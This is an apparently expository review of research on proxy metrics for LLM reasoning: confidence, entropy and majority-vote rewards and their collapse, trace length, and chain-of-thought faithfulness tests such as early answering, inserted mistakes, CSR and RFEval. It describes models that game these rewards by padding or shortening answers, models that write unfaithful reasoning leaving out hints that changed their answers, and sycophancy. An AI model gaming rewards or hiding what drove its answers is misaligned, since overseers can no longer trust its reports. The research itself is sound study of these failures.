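Sequence probability favours short responses because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. At 0.9 per token, a response of 3 tokens has a probability of 0.73 and one of 10 tokens has 0.35. A derivation of 1,000 tokens would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Averaging ln p over the tokens removes this bias, since the average is −0.105 at all three lengths.

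Rewarding low average entropy can encourage padding. If a model writes ten tokens with an entropy of 1.0 nat each, then repeats a phrase for 90 tokens with an entropy of 0.01 nats each, the average falls from 1.0 to 0.11 nats, although the first ten tokens are as uncertain as before.

Self-certainty depends heavily on the tokens that the model is least likely to write. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives one token 97% probability and the others 1% each scores 2.1 nats. If it gives the first token 99.7% and the others 0.1% each, the score rises to 3.8, though its output will hardly change. The score has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it even when there is little left to gain.

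### Three kinds of collapse in mathematics

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote worked as well as or better than rewarding correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while benchmark accuracy and the share of rewards that agreed with the answer key both fell.

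The five rewards failed in three ways:

- Sequence probability led to length collapse, in which the model wrote confident but overly brief answers.
- Both entropy rewards led to repetition collapse, in which the model padded its answers with repeated text.
- Self-certainty and majority voting led to a gradual decline, without a collapse during the first pass through the data.

The team also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples per question. These settings mostly affected how soon the decline came. Even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

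He et al. call eventual collapse inevitable, but one of their runs did not collapse before it ended. When they rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by majority voting, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout. This model had already learned from the reasoning traces of a much larger one. Almost none of the rewards were still correct by step 200 for the base model they compared it with.

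### Shrinking answers in programming

The same distilled model did collapse when Jin, Zhao and colleagues trained it on 6,753 programming problems in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). As rewards, they used self-certainty, the two entropy rewards, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. For comparison, they ran GRPO with its ordinary reward for passing tests.

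| Measure | Near the start | Certainty rewards, step 100 | GRPO, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy along the response | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

All four certainty rewards are averages, so the tendency of a product of probabilities to shrink with length cannot explain the shorter answers. A plausible reason is that exploring a hard problem involves many uncertain choices, so skipping the exploration lowers average entropy. If 6,000 exploratory tokens have an average entropy of 0.5 and 1,000 routine ones have 0.1, the overall average is 0.44, and it falls to 0.1 without the exploratory tokens. He et al. suggest dividing by length to remedy the brevity bias of sequence probability, but these results show that averaging alone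 does not prevent length collapse.

The answers do not always get shorter. In further runs with the token-level entropy reward, responses fell below 1,400 tokens with 8 or 12 samples per question but grew to about 8,100 with 16 samples, close to the limit of 8,192. The main comparison also used 16 samples, and the paper does not reconcile the two results.

The effect on accuracy took time to appear. With token-level entropy as the reward, the model solved 16.6% of problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at step 30, slightly more than GRPO's 15.4% at step 100, but its accuracy then declined. In the main comparison, accuracy fell furthest with self-certainty, to 9.3% by step 200. Self-certainty had been one of the two slowest rewards to fail in mathematics, so the ranking of these rewards in one domain is a poor guide to their ranking in another.

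Jin and colleagues also tried a random reward, in a version of the experiment that allowed longer responses. The model trained with it scored 27.5% on AIME 2024, higher than with any of the four certainty rewards, and 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, where the best certainty reward led to 14.5%. For this model, the certainty scores seem to have added little beyond the effect of random updates.

### Growing confidence in wrong answers

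Confidence is a useful proxy only while a model is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Jin and colleagues compared correct and incorrect programs after training. Training on self-certainty had made the model more certain of both and weakened the correlation between certainty and correctness, so its certainty distinguished them less well than the GRPO-trained model's did.

The correlation between confidence and correctness can reverse even without a certainty reward. In *Momentum for Reasoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied training with a plain reward for right answers and measured entropy at critical tokens, where the model was unusually uncertain and training had greatly changed its probabilities. Average entropy at these tokens started at about 1.6 in both right and wrong attempts, but it fell faster in the wrong ones and ended lower. A reward for confidence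 at those tokens would by then have favoured wrong attempts. The measurement covers only 5–10% of tokens, so it does not show that the model was more confident in wrong answers as a whole.

Chen and colleagues address this by combining the confidence signal with an answer key. Correct attempts get a higher reward when the model is confident at critical tokens, and incorrect attempts get a higher reward when it is uncertain. A second term rewards traces that make a correct answer more probable and penalises traces that make a wrong answer more probable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way had an average accuracy of 55.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for ordinary GRPO. The comparison figures came from other papers, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. Still, the result is reasonable support for using confidence alongside a check on correctness.

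### Trace length and difficulty

Length is an even simpler proxy. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. During training, the model's responses grew longer and its accuracy rose, and many researchers took the extra length as a sign of better reasoning.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 mathematics questions. The average length of correct responses grew from 621 characters to 4,965, and that of incorrect responses from 1,039 to 8,206. Length and accuracy both rose over training, but the trained model's incorrect responses were longer on average than its correct ones.

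Difficulty could explain why longer traces are less accurate. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and 5,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 40% right. Longer traces would be less accurate overall even if length had no effect on accuracy for any single question. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, a 2026 comparison of people and models on visual puzzles, five reasoning models tended to write longer traces on the puzzles that took people longer. The correlations were modest, between 0.16 and 0.30, but they suggest that length partly measures how hard a problem is.

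Comparing several traces for the same question removes much of this confounding. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) made this comparison and found that length mattered mainly on questions the model could solve some of the time. Accuracy on those questions peaked when a trace was about as long as the average correct one or slightly shorter, and fell when traces were longer or shorter than that. Accuracy stayed high at nearly any length on easy questions and stayed low on the hardest. This comparison still cannot show that cutting a long trace would help, since a trace may be long because the attempt had already gone wrong.

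Whether longer reasoning goes with higher accuracy also depends on the type of task. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found no clear link between length and accuracy on image-perception benchmarks, where more text does little to correct a misread picture. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), raising a model's reasoning effort made no significant difference on ToMBench, a test of understanding other people's beliefs and intentions.

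#### How much of a trace the model needs

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cut 1,880 correct traces short after each step and made the model answer immediately. It counted everything after the earliest cut that still produced a correct answer as redundant. Across four models and two mathematics benchmarks, the redundant share was between 61% and 93%. In six of the eight model-benchmark combinations, the first step was enough for at least half of the traces.

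These figures probably overstate the waste. As with TRACE, an early correct answer may be a guess, and here it counts even if the model would answer wrongly after the next step. When GPT-4o-mini read the shortened traces, the redundant share for Qwen3-30B-Thinking fell from about 91% to between 31% and 34%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model is better at reading its own style of trace. It may also have worked out the missing part itself. Either way, much of the text was not needed to reach the answer, so length is a poor measure of how much reasoning a problem required.

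Zhai and colleagues also prove that under a reward that depends only on the final answer, no finite expected stopping time is optimal. Intuitively, a model loses nothing by continuing if extra steps aren't penalised and might help. They propose penalising length. But the theorem describes an ideal policy, which real training may not approach. In Jin and colleagues' GRPO run, which rewarded only the final answer and capped response length, answers became shorter.

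### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Some growth in length comes from the training formula. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. In the earlier example, where two of eight answers were right, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. That is −0.0058 per token for a 100-token answer and −0.00058 per token for a 1,000-token answer, so the update discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as much. The same division favours short answers among the correct ones.

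So a model can write longer wrong answers without learning to reason better. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO* (2025) adds that hard training questions strengthen this effect, because the model gets more of them wrong. Liu and colleagues found the same division by response length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO builds, although PPO's formula does not include it.

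Dr. GRPO, a correction to GRPO, divides by a constant instead of by response length and no longer divides by the group's standard deviation. With ordinary GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept writing longer responses even after its reward gains had slowed. With Dr. GRPO, length grew much less and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were substantially shorter, while accuracy was similar.

The size of the bias in practice remains unclear. On 100 school mathematics problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that 100 steps of GRPO raised the average length of wrong answers only from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at about 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect on GRPO is small because right and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger bias in GSPO, a variant based on the probabilities of whole responses, where answers tend to get shorter.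 Because of these differences, it is unsafe to compare two models' reasoning by length unless their training formulas treat length in the same way.

### Counting words of reflection

Liu and colleagues found it difficult to count phrases such as "let me double-check", which seem to be more direct evidence of careful reasoning than length is. "Wait" and "try again" produced so many false positives that the team searched for 15 narrower terms instead. Even then, "check again" matched a solution that was only trying the next number in a list. A language model used as a second detector made different mistakes, so the team required both methods to agree.

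DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, already wrote such phrases before reinforcement learning. They became more frequent with training, but their presence alone is not evidence that training taught the model to reflect.

The team tested whether reflection was associated with better answers by sampling 100 responses from R1-Zero to each question in a set and comparing those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Each comparison used responses to the same question, so difficulty does not explain the result. Qian and colleagues found that banning "Wait" and similar words can lower accuracy, but that does not mean that a response with more of them is better.

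### Short runs and early warnings

The case for certainty and agreement rewards is strongest for short runs on few problems. He et al. trained a model with majority voting for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. After training on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half that with 512. He et al. think the smaller sets changed how the model handled those problems without much affecting the rest of its behaviour.

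This suits test-time training, in which a model trains on the test questions without seeing the answers. Majority voting on 40 competition problems raised accuracy on those problems and on a separate competition. But when Jin and colleagues trained on 279 LiveCodeBench programming problems, rewarding self-certainty lowered accuracy from 16% to 10%, although the decline came later than in their main experiment.

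It is less clear why small runs help. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its favoured answer was almost always wrong, and its accuracy on two other benchmarks still rose. The reward contained almost no correct information about those problems, so the gain must have come from something else. The model may have learned to present its answers in the expected format, an explanation for early gains that He et al. cite from another team.

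A model can also be trained briefly on self-certainty before ordinary training. Jin and colleagues switched to GRPO after 50 steps of self-certainty training and reached 15.1% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as the 15.4% from GRPO alone. When they switched after 105 steps, the model reached only 12.0%. Switching early may reduce the need for test cases, but it did not improve accuracy.

Self-certainty worked much better with one model, Qwen3-4B. It reached 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% for GRPO, and kept its lead until training ended at step 105. The two were almost equal on a newer version. Jin and colleagues attribute the better result to the model's greater capacity, but certainty rewards did worse than GRPO on a larger model with 7 billion parameters. They also didn't test a random reward on Qwen3-4B, so it is unknown how much the certainty signal itself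 contributed.

These scores are useful as diagnostics even when they are not optimised. A sudden fall in response length while certainty rises is an easily measured warning to check accuracy. Entropy can reveal a loss of variety, but it does not detect template collapse.

He and colleagues propose using the collapse as a diagnostic. They train a candidate model on majority voting and record the step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models normally. Detecting the collapse as they define it requires comparing the rewards with the true answers, although they say the test needs no answer key.

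## Whether the answer changes when the reasoning is altered

Researchers can compute confidence and length from finished outputs, but they need an experiment to find out whether a model used its written reasoning. They usually alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If a model's answer to the egg problem comes from the line "36 − 4 = 32", then changing that line to "36 + 4 = 40" should change the answer. If the model still answers 32, it may not have used the line. The amount the answer changes is called counterfactual sensitivity, and it serves as a proxy for faithfulness.

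But a model may also keep answering 32 because it read the altered line and recognised the mistake. A score based only on the final answer is the same in both cases, which matters most when developers train a model to raise the score.

### Early answering, inserted mistakes and filler text

Much of the later work builds on tests by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They sampled 100 reasoning traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

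In the early answering test, the researchers cut a trace off after each sentence, asked the model for an answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer after the full trace. They plotted this match rate against the share of the trace the model had read, and took the area over the curve as the score. The score is 0 if the answer never changes. Suppose the answers match 40% of the time with no reasoning, 50% after a third of the trace, 70% after two thirds and 100% at the end. The score is then 0.37.

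In the test of inserted mistakes, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning so that it contained an error. The original model then continued from that point and answered. In one question, 30% of a fictional population owned at least one television, 24% of those owned at least four, and the model had to find the share of the whole population that owned at least four. The second model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning. The original model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

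| Task | Early answering score | Inserted mistakes score | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
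| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The two tests rank the tasks in almost the same order. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. LogiQA had the second-highest scores, even though reasoning barely improved accuracy on it.

Extra tokens give a model more computation before it answers, so a trace might help even if its content is irrelevant. To check this, Lanham and colleagues ran a filler test, replacing the whole trace with repeated dots at lengths up to that of the longest real trace. Accuracy did not improve at any length. Rewording the traces also left accuracy almost unchanged, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a later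 version of the filler test to score single answers. An answer scores 1 if it changes when a single "..." replaces the trace, and 0 if it does not.

Lanham and colleagues interpret an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its answer is settled. They caution that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, since a model may correctly describe how it reached an answer it already had. They also had no independent way to observe the model's internal reasoning. In the inserted mistakes test, the answer may also stay the same because the model corrects the error as it continues writing, or because the edit didn't introduce a real mistake. The researchers judged that the edits produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth may not have.

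### Training models to respond to edits

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, turned the test into a training objective called Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR). A revision from January 2026 has a different title, *Causal Consistency Regularization*. For each training question, the method works as follows:

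1. The model writes a trace and an answer.
2. An editor, which is a small second network, changes the trace slightly, for example by replacing a minus sign with a plus sign.
3. A verifier checks that the original trace was valid and that the edited one is not. If either check fails, the question counts only towards ordinary training.
4. The model reads the edited trace, and the program compares its new answer probabilities with the original ones.

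The loss, which training tries to lower, is

−ln p(correct answer) − λ × KL(p‖p′)

where p is the model's answer distribution after the original trace, p′ is the distribution after the edited trace, and λ sets the strength of the second term. The main experiments used λ = 0.5. The minus sign before λ means that a larger difference between the two distributions lowers the loss.

Suppose that after the correct trace for the egg problem, a model gives 32 a probability of 90% and 40 a probability of 10%. The editor then changes the last line to add the broken eggs. If the model's probabilities stay the same, the KL divergence is 0. If the model now gives each answer 50%, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If it follows the edit and gives 40 a probability of 90%, the divergence is 1.76 nats. With λ = 0.5, following the edit lowers the loss by 0.88, while an even split lowers it by only 0.18. Becoming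 completely certain of 32 after the correct trace would lower the loss by 0.11.

Akter and colleagues argue that a faithful model should change its prediction, or at least become less certain, when its reasoning is broken. Their objective rewards a changed prediction much more than reduced certainty. They also tried rewarding uncertainty after an edit, which made answers more sensitive but reduced accuracy more. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it would reach 5.9 nats if the model lowered the probability of the answer 32 to 0.1% after the edit.

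Counterfactual Outcome Sensitivity (COS) is the percentage of correctly answered questions on which an edit to the reasoning changes the final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-13B had a COS of 22.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% after training with a process reward model, and 85.1% after CSR. Accuracy was 81.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 80.5% with CSR, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. The gains were smaller where reasoning has no clear operators to swap. In a test that required models to retrieve passages and answer from them, COS rose from 18.3% to 34.9%.

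#### When the right answer lowers the score

In one example from the paper, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys 4 packs of crayons for 2 dollars each. In the correct trace, she spends 8 dollars and has 20 − 8 = 12 left. The edit changes only the minus sign to a plus, so the trace reads "20 + 8 = 12" and still ends with her having 12 dollars left. Given the edited trace, the ordinary model answers 12, while the model trained with CSR answers 28.

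Akter and colleagues take this as evidence that the ordinary model ignores its reasoning and that the trained one relies on it. But the model could have arrived at 12 in at least three ways, all of which COS counts as insensitive. It may have ignored the trace, or it may have recognised that spending money means subtracting it. It may also have copied the 12 that the edited trace gives as its result, in which case it relied on the trace completely.

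The trained model's answer, 28, appears nowhere in the trace. To get it, the model had to ignore the stated result and recompute the sum with the altered sign. The answer does depend on the reasoning, but only narrowly, and it is wrong on an easy question. COS would also have counted 7 or 500 as a success, because it records only whether the answer changed. A model that detected the error would answer 12 both times, so it would get no credit from COS or from the KL term in training. Optimising this score therefore discourages models from detecting errors in their own reasoning.

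The best defence of CSR is that it is meant to measure faithfulness, not ability. An auditor who reads "20 + 8" and sees the answer 12 cannot tell how the model got there, whereas an answer of 28 at least follows from the written operation. Preferring 28 is reasonable if the model can only follow the mistake or silently override it. However, a model could also state the mistake and then correct it, which would inform the auditor and give the right answer. CSR does not give the model a chance to do this, because it measures the answer probabilities directly after the edited trace.

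#### How much the evidence on gaming shows

A model trained on a few kinds of edit might learn a trick, such as changing its answer whenever a plus sign looks out of place. Akter and colleagues address this by comparing several ways of making the edits during training:

| Training | COS on GSM8K (%) | COS on HotpotQA (%) | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.4 | 25.1 | Baseline unfaithfulness |
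| CSR with fixed edits | 71.3 | 68.7 | Vulnerable to gaming |
| CSR with diverse edits | 82.1 | 79.8 | Reduced gaming risk |
| CSR with a learned editor | 85.1 | 84.6 | Genuine faithfulness |

HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several documents. The table shows that more varied edits produce a higher COS, but this is not evidence against gaming, because a model might be gaming COS itself. To show that the model with fixed edits had learned a trick, the researchers would need a second measure on which it did badly.

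The training objective and the reported metric also measure nearly the same thing. Training raises the KL divergence between the answer distributions before and after an edit, and COS counts how often the most probable answer changes after an edit, so COS should rise if the optimisation works at all. The learned editor strengthens this link because it is rewarded for edits that cause a large KL divergence. Removing that reward lowered COS by 12.2 points on average. In mathematics, 72% of the editor's changes fell in the last 30% of the steps, so a model could score well by recomputing the last line, as in the crayon example.

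Results on unfamiliar edits are better evidence. After training on arithmetic edits, the model had a COS of 71.4% when the edits changed comparison signs and 64.2% when they changed words such as "all" and "some", compared with 12.3% and 8.7% for the ordinary model. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned a trick tied to particular symbols. Rewording the text without changing its meaning left 94.3% of the trained model's correct HotpotQA answers unchanged, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary model, so training did not simply make the model erratic. Transfer to other datasets was weaker. A model trained on GSM8K reached 51.7% on AQuA, where the ordinary model scored 34.2%.

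In these tests, every changed answer still counts as a success. The results support the claim that the model responds to more kinds of damage than it saw in training, but they do not show that its traces describe how it normally reaches its answers. With a weak verifier, only 61% of the accepted edits really broke the reasoning, yet COS on GSM8K still reached 71.8%. The model had apparently become more sensitive even though it was often trained to change its answer after a harmless edit.

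Optimising harder for the objective eventually lowered both COS and accuracy. COS on GSM8K peaked at 85.8% with λ = 0.6 and fell to 78.9% with λ = 1, while accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.8%. The exact figures warrant some caution, because the paper also divides the GSM8K test questions into four groups by how well the edit worked, and the weighted average of the groups' scores is 80.0%, not 85.1%. Akter and colleagues had not released their code when they posted the paper, so outsiders could not easily resolve the discrepancy.

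They also prove that their measure detects reliance on a trace at least as well as deleting tokens from it does. The proof assumes that the edits target the actual causes of the answer, which the experiment is supposed to find out. The researchers describe the theory as a guide and not a guarantee in practice.

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a related method. They train a model on questions paired with flawed traces, teaching it to give the wrong answer that each trace leads to. They also stop it from attending directly to the question when it writes its final answer. They report an average relative gain in faithfulness of 37% over the strongest competing methods, measured partly by early answering and filler text. But a model that can't look back at the question has little to answer from when its trace is replaced with dots, so its answers will tend to change regardless of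 what its traces normally contain.

### Open and silent corrections

A better test would distinguish a model that corrects a mistake openly from one that does so silently. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, with 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, law and the review of research papers. Each problem comes with flawed reasoning, written by OpenAI's o3, that argues for a particular wrong answer. The researchers first let a model solve the problem normally, then insert the flawed reasoning at the start of the model's reasoning and let it continue.

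o3 also reads both outputs and identifies the position, or stance, that each part supports. The parts are the reasoning, an optional explanation and the final answer. A model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets two conditions:

- Stance consistency: in both outputs, each part supports the same answer as the part before it, or points out the specific step that it rejects.
- Causal influence: inserting the flawed reasoning changes the stance of the model's reasoning or of its final answer.

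The test includes only problems where the flawed reasoning contradicts the model's original stance, because an unchanged answer would otherwise be uninformative. Suppose a model originally answers 12 to the crayon problem and the inserted reasoning argues for 28. The table compares COS with the conditions in *RFEval*.

| What the model does next | Counts towards COS? | Faithful under *RFEval*? |
|---|---|---|
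| Continues to 28 and answers 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts 28 in its reasoning, then explains that adding was wrong and answers 12 | No | Yes |
| Accepts 28 in its reasoning, then answers 12 without comment | No | No |
| Rejects the addition at once, and both reasons and answers 12 | No | No |

*RFEval* therefore accepts some open corrections that COS would count as failures, and it rejects silent ones. The last row is less satisfactory because the model handled the mistake well but still fails, since neither its reasoning nor its answer ended up different from before. Like COS, the combined score is biased against models that are hard to mislead, though the two conditions at least show which one a model failed.

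Han and colleagues tested twelve open models and found that 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because of inconsistent stances. Resistance to being misled therefore cannot explain most of the failures. Failures were most common in mathematics and code, and larger models were not reliably better. Some models were available both with and without reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, and comparing these versions suggests that reinforcement learning can lower faithfulness even when accuracy does not fall.

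The results depend on o3 classifying the outputs correctly. When the team checked, o3 closely matched human annotators, with an F1 of 0.952 for identifying stances and 93.8% accuracy in judging whether a model had pointed out a flaw. The benchmark works less well for closed models because their providers often prevent outsiders from editing the reasoning. When the team supplied the flawed reasoning in a conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's text.

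### Sensitivity and task difficulty

The title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) sums up a general objection to these scores. If a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, altering the written reasoning will not change its answer, so apparent unfaithfulness may be a sign of ability.

The figures from Lanham and colleagues fit this objection well. Across their eight tasks, the early answering score correlates at −0.94 with accuracy without reasoning, meaning that the model's answers depended more on the trace on tasks where it was less accurate unaided. The exact value means little with so few tasks, but the pattern also appears in their other experiments. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems whose difficulty the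 researchers controlled, answers changed less often on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that a model relies more on its reasoning when it cannot manage without it.

Weak models can distort the score in the other direction. If a model picks at random among five options each time, its answer will change in 80% of cases, whether or not the trace was edited. Researchers therefore need a control in which they ask the model again with the trace intact.

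A low score can still be accurate for a particular answer. If a model would have answered 32 anyway, its trace did not determine the answer, and an auditor should know that. But when scores differ between models, or between tasks for the same model, it is a mistake to attribute the whole difference to how honestly the models report their reasoning. The fairest comparison would use models that have similar accuracy on the same questions when they answer without reasoning.

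The objection applies less clearly to scores that also examine consistency. Han and colleagues found that, after accounting for differences between models and tasks, the link between accuracy and their faithfulness score was weak and not statistically significant. Accuracy therefore can't substitute for faithfulness, but this result doesn't answer the objection to scores that count only changed answers.

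### Deleting steps, and models that are easier to mislead

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a simpler edit to test 16 recent models, including several closed ones. They deleted one sentence of the trace at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also showed the model one sentence alone and recorded how often it recovered the original answer, which they call sufficiency. Their combined score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency), so it is highest when every step matters and no single step is enough to recover the answer.

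On GSM8K, deleting a sentence changed 87.5% of o4-mini's answers, and a single sentence recovered the answer only 1.7% of the time. The combined score is 0.875 × (1 − 0.017) = 0.86. GPT-5.4's figures were 8.8% and 80.3%, which give a score of 0.017. Basu and Chakraborty describe o4-mini's reasoning as genuine. In other models they found reasoning that was decorative, or that improved accuracy even though no particular step mattered. Kimi-K2.5, for example, was 94 points more accurate on GSM8K when it reasoned first, but deleting a sentence changed its answer only 1% of the time. A trace that states each result twice would give the same pattern, because deleting one copy leaves the other.

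Some of the figures are difficult to interpret as measures of reasoning. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, one sentence of o4-mini's trace recovered the original answer 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing would recover it about half the time. Reordering the sentences changed 91% of the answers, although the order of the arguments should rarely matter for such a judgement. This is probably because o4-mini often gave no usable answer when it received a damaged trace, in which case its high score partly reflects how it handles unusual input.

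Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks determines whether a model's reasoning is genuine or decorative. This seems to conflict with the finding in *RFEval*, although the two studies use different models and scores. The evidence is also partly circular, because xAI has not disclosed whether it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode this way, and Basu and Chakraborty classified the model by its behaviour. Nemotron-Ultra, which they list among the models without such training, had a necessity of 88.7% on GSM8K.

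In the same study, models with high combined scores were also more prone to sycophancy, the tendency to adopt whatever a user suggests. A plausible reason is that a model whose answer depends heavily on the text in front of it will follow that text even when it is wrong. If so, rewarding sensitivity could make models easier to mislead. Basu and Chakraborty try to correct for this by multiplying their score by one minus the model's rate of sycophancy. The corrected score correlated at 0.66 with how well models detect errors, but with only 11 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

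### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Edits to the text have to suit the task, since a program that swaps plus and minus signs is of no use for legal arguments. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, developed scores that work on any task. In a faithful model, they argue, information should flow from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer, without a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. They divide this into three properties, with P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer:

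- Sufficiency: the trace determines the answer, so the entropy H(A|C) is low.
- Completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so the mutual information I(P;A|C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

Anwar and colleagues rewarded the information that the trace adds once the question is known, and completeness reverses that quantity. Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency with a separate model, so that a trace cannot score well just because the model that wrote it can interpret it. They tried two kinds of score for the other two properties.

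The KL-based scores measure how much the answer distribution changes when the model loses access to part of its input. To measure completeness, the researchers stop the answer tokens from attending to the prompt and compute the KL divergence between the normal answer distribution and the blocked one. A large value indicates a shortcut, in which the answer draws on the prompt directly instead of through the trace. To measure necessity, they block the trace instead, and a large value indicates that the answer depends on it.

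The gradient-based scores use the gradient of the answer's loss to measure how strongly a tiny change to each input token would affect the answer. These effects are added up separately for the prompt, the trace and the answer, and each sum is divided by the overall total to give that part's share. If the sums are 20, 60 and 20, the prompt's share is 0.2 and the trace's is 0.6. A large share for the prompt suggests that the model took a shortcut, and a large share for the trace suggests that the trace is necessary for the answer.

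#### A score that ranked two models the wrong way round

To check these scores, Jia and colleagues inserted hints into graduate-level science questions and kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. They counted a trace as faithful if it acknowledged the hint's influence, which Qwen3-8B's traces did in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's did in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient scores ranked the two models in the same order. The KL-based necessity score also differed significantly between the models in statistical tests, but it ranked DeepSeek's model as more faithful.

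The researchers attribute this to a bias in the score but don't identify its source. The bias may arise because the hint remains in the prompt when they block the trace. A model that follows a hint openly may reach the same answer from the prompt alone, so its trace looks unnecessary. The score is a KL divergence, so it also depends on what the model would have answered without the trace. Suppose two models each give their final answer a 99% probability after reading their traces. Without the trace, the first model spreads its probability evenly over four options, leaving that answer at 25%, while the second puts nearly all of its probability on a different option, leaving the original answer at 1%. Their necessity scores are 1.32 and 4.50 nats, although both models needed the trace to reach their answer.

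The KL-based completeness score had a separate problem when models were almost certain of their answers. In a model trained to repair code, the score varied strongly with the entropy of the answer, but in no consistent direction. The gradient-based score varied much more smoothly. The KL formula itself depends on the model's initial confidence. On a question with two options, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats if blocking the prompt halves an answer's probability from 100% to 50%, but 0.19 nats if it halves the probability from 60% to 30%. Training often makes models more certain, so the KL-based score could change during training even if the use of shortcuts did not.

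Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient-based scores, and keep the KL-based ones for people who can't access a model's weights. The evidence for the gradient scores is still thin, because it comes from a single pair of models and relies on another proxy to judge which one is more faithful. The shares of the prompt, trace and answer must add up to 1, so the two gradient scores are not independent evidence. They may also partly measure length. If the trace in the earlier example became twice as long and each of its tokens had the same effect as before, its share would rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

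A very short trace can also satisfy all three properties. Suppose a model works out the egg problem internally, writes "The answer is 32" as its entire trace, and then copies the number into its final answer. The trace determines the answer, the prompt has no further effect on it, and changing the number in the trace changes the answer. But an auditor would learn nothing from the trace about how the model arrived at 32.

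## Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers can also assess faithfulness with a counterfactual mention test, in which they change the question instead of the reasoning. They insert a word or a hint, ask the model again, and check whether the answer changes and whether the model's explanation mentions the insertion. Suppose a model answers 32 to the egg problem, but answers 40 when someone adds "My teacher thinks the answer is 40". If it explains only that broken eggs should be added, it has left out the teacher's opinion, the only difference between the two questions.

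Editing a trace can test only reasoning that comes before the answer. A mention test also works on explanations a model writes after answering, which can still be faithful. Several of the experiments below used such explanations, so their results may not carry over to the traces of reasoning models.

### Explanations that repeat the whole question

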